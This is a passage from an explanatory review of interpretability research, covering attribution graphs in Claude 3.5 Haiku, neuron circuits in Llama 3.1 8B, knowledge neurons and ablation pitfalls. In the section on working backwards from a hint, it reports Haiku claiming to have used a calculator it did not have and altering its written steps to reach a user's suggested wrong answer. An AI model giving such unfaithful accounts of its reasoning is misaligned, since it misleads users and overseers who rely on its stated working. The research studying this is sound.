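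Replacing all the MLPs with the learned features gives a replacement model. In a test on prompts that an 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but the error terms would ensure this however poor the features were.

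With these parts frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s,

h(t) = Σ a(s) × w(s→t)

and each term in the sum is an edge of the graph. To take invented numbers, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, 1 directly from features for Dallas and 1 from error terms, for a total of 7. If its threshold is 5, removing the Texas features would lower the total to 4 and switch it off.

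A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, and so on, so the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If the Texas features supply 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 50% of the input to the logit, that path has a strength of 0.2. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically leaves a tenth as many, which together explain about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and label them.

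The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers steer groups of features in that model and measure the effect on other features and on the output. Some agreement between the diagram and these tests is automatic, because the procedure blocks knock-on effects below a chosen layer, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the output. Across many pairs of features, the diagram's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating one feature changed the other. The scores were much worse at predicting effects many layers away.

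### From Dallas to Sacramento

In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. The Texas features and the features for saying a capital together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have a direct positive edge to "Austin", a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from the matching question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

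This swap produced the specific wrong answer that the two-step account predicts, as did the J-lens swaps in newer Claude models. Neither result shows how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs without intervention. Swaps involving places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

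### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path adds approximate values and gets about 92. Another uses only the last digits. It contains a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. Inhibiting the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have produced an answer ending in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly what happens when one fails.

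The features that pair up last digits work like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y directly has an input of the form p(x) + q(y). For any choice of p and q,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the table entries serve as an intermediate step.

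Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku also used the same table entry, for 6 and 9, in text that posed no arithmetic problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helped Haiku predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the entry with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 both made Haiku more likely to say "9" and supplied 9 to the multiplication. Other features, which detected the type of expression, influenced which of these effects determined the output.

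When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Both accounts involve adding 6 and 9, but the researchers' account includes a rough estimate instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

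The researchers' account may also be partly a product of their method. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode raised this problem in a joint August 2025 report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. Other work suggests that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and use trigonometry to add them. But attribution graphs of the same task show only table entries, and the report warns that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two descriptions complementary, because a number's last digit corresponds to its position around a circle of ten.

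### Planning a rhyme

A model could write a rhyming line by choosing the last word only when it gets there, or by picking the word in advance and composing the line to reach it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote a second line about hunger ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

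Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same features influenced the word "like" in the original line, which leads up to the comparison with a rabbit. In another test, the team suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" at one position at a time, which had an effect only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time, even when this spoiled the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "light", it wrote one ending in "green".

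These results are good evidence of planning in Haiku, but the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model sometimes writes without planning.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted the steering test to four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked at only one position, as in Haiku, but that position was almost always the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also had the most effect on their own words there. A single effective position is therefore evidence of planning only if it comes well before the word.

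When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let the models write the whole line, that word came first in the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin may have chosen the wrong features, having no attribution graphs and selecting features by the words they promote. But another test, which used no transcoder, replaced the entire activation at the newline, at every layer, with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

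Size seems to explain part of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the advantage of probing at the newline over probing at the start of the next line rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. A probe shows only that the rhyme can be decoded, but *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the newline can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B. Steering there doesn't change it in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large, so size isn't the whole explanation.

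Large models may also rhyme without planning the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3 models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make the model attend back to the end of the first line, and rhyming features then determine the word.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three cases in which Haiku wrote out its working. In one, asked for the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64 on the way. In another, asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

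In the third case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 radians by 5. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but the correct value is about 0.755. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for dividing by 5 led to "0.8", and inhibiting them moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku changed its written steps to reach the new one, whereas in the square-root problem it always arrived at the correct root.

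Varying the hint is enough to show that it determined the result, and requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how Haiku got from the hint to the result, through a division that appears nowhere in the written working. It doesn't show why Haiku relied on the hint, because that depends on what the model attends to, and the method takes attention as given. For the calculator case, Lindsey and colleagues also note that the model might have done a real calculation that the graph couldn't show.

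### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample, and say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

With a success rate this low, failing to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's answer depends on a hidden step. Suppose also that a graph would reveal such a step a quarter of the time and would never show one that doesn't exist. If the graph shows no hidden step, the probability falls only to 0.375 / 0.875, or about 43%.

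Some of the failures come from error terms, which have no inputs and can't be interpreted. Ameisen and colleagues wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Other failures involve features that are switched off. Haiku's features for being unable to answer are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features would omit this suppression, even though it may be why the model answers.

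Frozen attention causes the most serious gap in these graphs. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier word, which is the main thing to explain about an induction circuit. In another example, Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it chose B. The graph traced this choice to the letter B in the question but left out how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

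### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill this gap. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that attends (the query, q) and the one it might attend to (the key, k). Before softmax,

score = qᵀ W k

where W is a matrix belonging to the head. If q and k are sums of features with activations a(i) and b(j) and directions v(i) and u(j), then, leaving out constants and errors,

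score = Σ a(i) b(j) × v(i)ᵀ W u(j)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature marking "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name from these heads' keys, Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option where a feature marking correct answers was active. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed Haiku's answer. But error terms obscured how the feature became active on "1945", so the analysis did not explain the central step, how Haiku identified the correct date.

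The method also gave an unexpected picture of how Haiku checks statements. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is a particular colour, one set of heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted, and another set did so if it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. The same heads responded in the expected way to "18+5=23?", where features for numbers five apart interacted with the "5". Haiku therefore seems to check a sum by a different route from the one it uses to work one out.

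These graphs use SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Other groups have developed alternatives. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small, interpretable subspaces that determine where heads attend in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The research group OpenMOSS added interpretable attention units to transcoder graphs, and Neuronpedia can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas question.

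### From one prompt to a whole task

Anthropic released open-source code for attribution graphs in May 2025, and by August users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. In the joint report, the replications generally produced sensible graphs with some uninterpretable parts. The small open models that the groups used often had less interesting mechanisms than Haiku. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a Gemma 3 model that also processes images, though human experts still derive the final circuits.

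Interpreting a graph by hand takes one to two hours, which limits how many prompts anyone can compare. Several projects group features automatically. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters features by their responses to related prompts, and *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes them by what drives them and what they contribute to. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features and asked it to sort them, which cost about five cents for a small graph.

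They tried this with Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the missing step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the missing step in 97 of them, and missed such features in two of the other three. Switching the groups off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. This evidence is much broader than the single Dallas graph and comes from an unselected set of questions, but it covers only one simple task. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

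Even if 97 graphs contain a similar step, one circuit may not handle all 97 questions. The joint report describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it computes x + y. Combining traces is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Two prompts can therefore involve the same mechanism even though their graphs share few nodes.

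The circuits for addition come closest to showing an algorithm for a whole task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which let them specify exactly when each feature was active. They then examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features that act as table entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Outside such narrow domains, the weights are hard to interpret because many large weights link features that are never active together, and so have no effect. Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled some features when they judged them only by examples of ordinary text.

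The cases show that models can compute intermediate results they don't write down, and that these results affect the answer. A general account of reasoning would also have to predict whether a model will use the intermediate step or a shortcut on a new question, and when it will fail. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, strengthening the features for the missing state or country raised the probability of the right answer even on questions Gemma had got wrong, so some of its errors may come from an intermediate step that is present but too weak. If the strength of that step predicted which new questions the model would get wrong, the circuit would explain something about the task as well as about individual prompts.

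## Can steps of reasoning be traced to individual neurons?

Attribution graphs show Claude 3.5 Haiku reaching "Austin" by way of Texas, but most of their nodes belong to a transcoder rather than the model. A circuit made of the model's own neurons would need no second network and leave no reconstruction errors. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, challenged the usual objection that such a circuit would be far too large. They looked for neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, first for a point of grammar and then for the question about Dallas.

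### Which numbers to count

The nodes of such a circuit could be the activations of an MLP's neurons or the entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies used the vector's entries when they compared neurons with SAE features.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the output vector has 4,096 entries, and one active neuron can change nearly all of them. A circuit built from entries may therefore need thousands of nodes to capture one neuron's effect, which may help explain why circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues themselves point to the nonlinearity, which gives the neurons a privileged basis that the output vector lacks. The activations' scores were also more uneven, with more extreme values. When a few nodes have most of the effect, a circuit that keeps only the highest-scoring nodes needs fewer of them.

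This closed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features. A better way of scoring the neurons closed the rest.

### Tracing an answer back in one pass

The scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), is a variant of the gradient estimates that researchers use in place of real patching. An ordinary gradient can be misleading where an activation function levels off. SiLU, for example, reaches its lowest value of about −0.28 when its input is about −1.28. The gradient there is zero, so the input seems to have no effect. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, about 0.22, as a fixed multiplier.

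RelP also freezes the attention weights and the scaling in each normalisation step, as attribution graphs do. The frozen model gives the same output on the text in question, but its remaining steps are only additions and multiplications. The score of a neuron is then

score = (activation − comparison activation) × gradient in the frozen model

The comparison activation comes from a contrasting prompt, or is zero if there isn't one. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron.

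Gated neurons need a correction. With the switch frozen at a multiplier s, the activation is

s × (g·x) × (u·x)

and the incoming vector x appears twice. If g·x is 4 and u·x is 2, then s is 0.98 and the activation is 7.86. Tracing the activation back to x gives 7.86 through the gate and another 7.86 through the other input, twice the amount there is to explain. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this point. Without the correction, a path's score would double at every gated MLP along the way.

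*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates with the effects of real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP. But when Arora and colleagues used whole MLPs and attention heads as nodes on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, RelP's average distance from the full model was 0.08, the same as for a version of edge attribution patching.

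Freezing attention has the same cost here as in attribution graphs, since the circuit can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas".

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

The grammar task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". In some sentences, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to the best circuits of SAE features. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with SAE features.

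The team examined a 500-node circuit more closely for the sentences with a phrase such as "near the cars". At the subject, they generally found middle-layer neurons that encode whether a noun is singular or plural. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, they found neurons in very late layers that encode the verb's form, including one that fires before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. This is roughly the order one would expect, with the subject's number represented first and the verb form later.

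The connections between neurons are much harder to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. A person could inspect 200 neurons one at a time, but not that many connections. Subject-verb agreement also requires very little reasoning, since the model only has to carry one property of the subject forward to the verb.

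### Dallas in the neurons of Llama

Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions that require an intermediate step, all of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and gave them to the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They traced the sum of the five highest logits back to individual neurons and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of it. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every task at many positions, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

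From these the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, matching the categories that Anthropic's team had found in Haiku. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) | Did the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
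| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes, to the capital of another state |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The order of the layers broadly fits the two-step account, since the Dallas neurons come before the Texas neurons and the "say Austin" neurons come last. Suppressing the Texas neurons also caused the error the account predicts. A different model, studied through different units, gave strikingly similar results.

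The way the neurons were chosen makes this result less impressive. The 23 are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers knew which groups to look for. Among 257 descriptions, someone looking for Texas and capitals has a good chance of finding them even if other neurons contribute most to the answer. The group names also don't fully match the neurons in them. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words ending in "un". Steering shows that five of the groups can affect the answer, but the researchers chose a strength for each group, up to four times normal and in either direction, so it doesn't show how much the 23 neurons contribute at their normal strength.

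The measure may also select neurons that don't help with the choice. It sums five logits, so a neuron can qualify by raising all five equally, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

A test of one neuron across all 50 questions is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its automatically generated description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation from zero to twice its normal value. In most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

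The mistaken answer "Texas" means that the model had found the right state and failed only at the next step. But the same neuron matters for other states too, so it can't be where the model stores the link between Texas and Austin. It seems to help signal that the model should name the state's capital, while other parts of the model supply the name.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways of grouping and describing the neurons.

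### Grouping the neurons automatically

The same team published such a method, *ADAG*, in April 2026. *ADAG* finds that the usual descriptions of neurons rely too heavily on the text right around the token where a neuron activates. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. *ADAG* therefore measures how much every earlier token contributed to the activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer.

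It then groups neurons that are alike in both respects. If a is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, then

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons that respond to the same words but push towards opposite answers might have a = 0.9 and b = 0. A plain average would give them a similarity of 0.45, while this formula gives 0. The difference matters because opposing neurons in the same group would partly cancel each other out when a researcher steered it.

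A language model describes each group, and another model predicts the group's measurements from the description. For eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input measurements and 0.81 with the real effects. Predictions from a human expert's descriptions had correlations of 0.78 and 0.65. The automatic system had an advantage because it could make 20 attempts at each description and keep the best-scoring one.

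The researchers then ran the whole procedure on the capital questions, sorting the neurons into 64 groups. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% for the Dallas question. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Switching off another group, which worked against the answer, raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

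Much of the objection about hand-picked neurons does not apply to these results, because the software formed and labelled the groups. A person still chose the number of groups, and most groups had little effect when the researchers switched them off one at a time. "Austin" remained the top answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so the model has another way of reaching that answer. It might use other neurons for Texas, or a direct association between Dallas and Austin like the one in Haiku.

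### Arithmetic from rough rules

The steps in arithmetic are less clear than the two steps in finding a capital. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models have learned a general procedure for arithmetic, as children do, or have memorised the answers. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that covered all four operations. In Llama 3 8B, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model gives its answer in one step.

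Activation patching on Llama 3 8B produced an arithmetic circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs, with an average faithfulness of 0.96. The heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onward compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

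Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each important neuron against the two numbers in the prompt. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a fixed number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such pattern, counting a match when the prompts that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the pattern.

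No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, the rule for 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A neuron for numbers ending in 8 would promote 158, 168 and 178 among them, and a third rule could single out 158. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers it promotes, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

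To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other prompts. They also used the rules to predict which neurons each prompt would need. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

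The rules identified the neurons behind correct answers well but were less useful for explaining mistakes. The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the failures do not appear to result from too few rules applying. However, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the failed prompts.

The contrast with an algorithm also depends on what counts as one. Combining a range with a last digit would be an algorithm if the rules covered every case reliably. In these models they don't, because a neuron for a rule often fails to fire on prompts the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types of rule to look for, and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

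Two later studies support the main parts of this account. Attribution graphs for addition in Haiku show one path for a rough estimate of the sum and another for its last digit. Arora and colleagues looked for last-digit neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution almost completely separated the sums ending in that digit from the others. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 contributed more to a random sum ending in 1 than to a random other sum 99.9% of the time.

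They also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal notation, no neuron did much better than chance, so the search doesn't find a good neuron for just any pattern. The neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may represent an estimate of the sum. The study confirms the kinds of neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found, but it didn't test whether a more general procedure organises them.

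The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. One neuron helps with sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in texts on American presidents. Another contributes when the tens digit is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. Both descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text, but a reader would not guess from them that the neurons help with addition.

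### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Long before these studies, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that single neurons hold facts. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to the right answer, and kept those that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, which they called knowledge neurons.

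Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.2 of these neurons, while unrelated facts shared almost none. When the researchers edited the neurons' output vectors to replace one fact with another, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

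The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average for each kind of fact was between two and five. The effects are also modest. If the right answer had a probability of 60%, a 29% reduction would lower it to about 43%, which is often still enough to make it the most likely answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found two neurons in BERT, one for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made other plural words less likely too, including "two", "both" and "several". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar, because suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely. That word occurs more often with plural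 nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting".

In the grammar tests that Niu and colleagues report in detail, suppressing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's predictions. They also cite results on factual knowledge in two larger models, where edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time.

A stronger method called ROME, which edits the weights of an MLP, succeeded in over 96% of cases, but its effects were narrow. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

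That conclusion may go too far. An unedited model could also store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". If so, the failed edit shows only that it changed one of two copies. But the criticism of the original claim is well supported, because any neuron whose output vector points partly towards "Dublin" can make that answer more likely, whether or not it has anything to do with capitals. Shone and Dunlap's later finding that changing a fact usually takes many neurons is also evidence against storage in only four neurons.

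### A step, a word or a share

A neuron represents an intermediate result only if the effect of changing it depends on the question. Suppressing a neuron for Texas should make the model name another state's capital when the question asks for a capital, and another state's governor when it asks for a governor. Suppressing the two Texas neurons in Llama together had the first of these effects. Neuron 8079 represents something to be done with the state rather than the state itself. It is the best example so far of a single neuron with a consistent role in a reasoning step, at least for questions about American capitals.

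A neuron that only promotes a word should raise that word's logit whatever the question. Two of the three "say Austin" neurons are in Llama's last layer. No later layer can use their output, so within that forward pass they can't supply an intermediate result and can only change the logits of possible next words. The neuron for words ending in "un" would probably promote "Austin" as much in a text about Jane Austen's namesakes as in one about Texas, which would be easy to check.

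Some steps of reasoning are not represented by any single neuron. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for particular languages, for meanings such as "hot", and for scales such as temperature, but none that represented "opposite" on every prompt. In arithmetic, too, a neuron may be accurately labelled "results between 150 and 180", but that label leaves 31 possible answers. One has to add up the contributions of the whole group of neurons to explain the answer, and switch the relevant ones off together to test that explanation.

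## How would anyone know that a circuit explanation is the right one?

Researchers have found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a transcoder's features in one model and in neurons in another, and interventions supported both accounts. But such tests can support a wrong explanation or count against a right one. Models partly compensate for damage, a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and several incompatible explanations may fit the same network.

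### Backups that hide a part's role

Suppose part of a model computes

output = max(A, B)

and both A and B are 5. Removing A leaves max(0, 5), which is still 5, and so does removing B. Someone who ablates one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the output to 0. If A is 5 and B is 3, removing A lowers the output by only 2, even though A supplies all of it in the intact model.

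The backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave roughly like this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's answer. Then they replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement also disrupts later layers that use the output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they replaced the output of attention layer 18. For middle layers, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the loss.

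Backups don't account for all of this repair. Late MLPs in the model often lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when that answer has less support. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to a logit and a later MLP normally subtracts 3. Without the attention layer, the MLP subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 5. The model seems to have repaired 60% of the damage, although no other part has taken over the attention layer's role.

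Such corrections are common even in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The average cosine between the two was about −0.2, so if the vectors were equally long, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but has backup heads, so backup and correction seem to be separate phenomena.

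Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. Later parts of the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads, by an amount that varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For example, if the head supplies 0.5 of the correct token's logit of 15, and normalisation scales up the rest by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5, or 14.79. The loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even if no later head or MLP has changed its output.

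McGrath and colleagues point out that the repair is usually incomplete, so removing parts one at a time still gives some information. Removing them in combination reveals backups, but there are many combinations to test, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can also hold later parts at their original values when they remove an earlier one, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did. This measures what the part does in the intact model, which an explanation of the model's reasoning needs to describe. Ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without the part, which researchers need to know if they plan to disable a behaviour.

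### One circuit, many scores

The circuit for sentences about Mary and John reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference. Wang's team got this figure by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the circuit with other methods that seemed just as reasonable. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially. Using activations from another sentence instead of an average lowered them, as did ignoring the token positions at which the circuit's heads are supposed to work. Some versions scored above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which specified both connections and positions, had a median score well over 100%.

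A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In the real data, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

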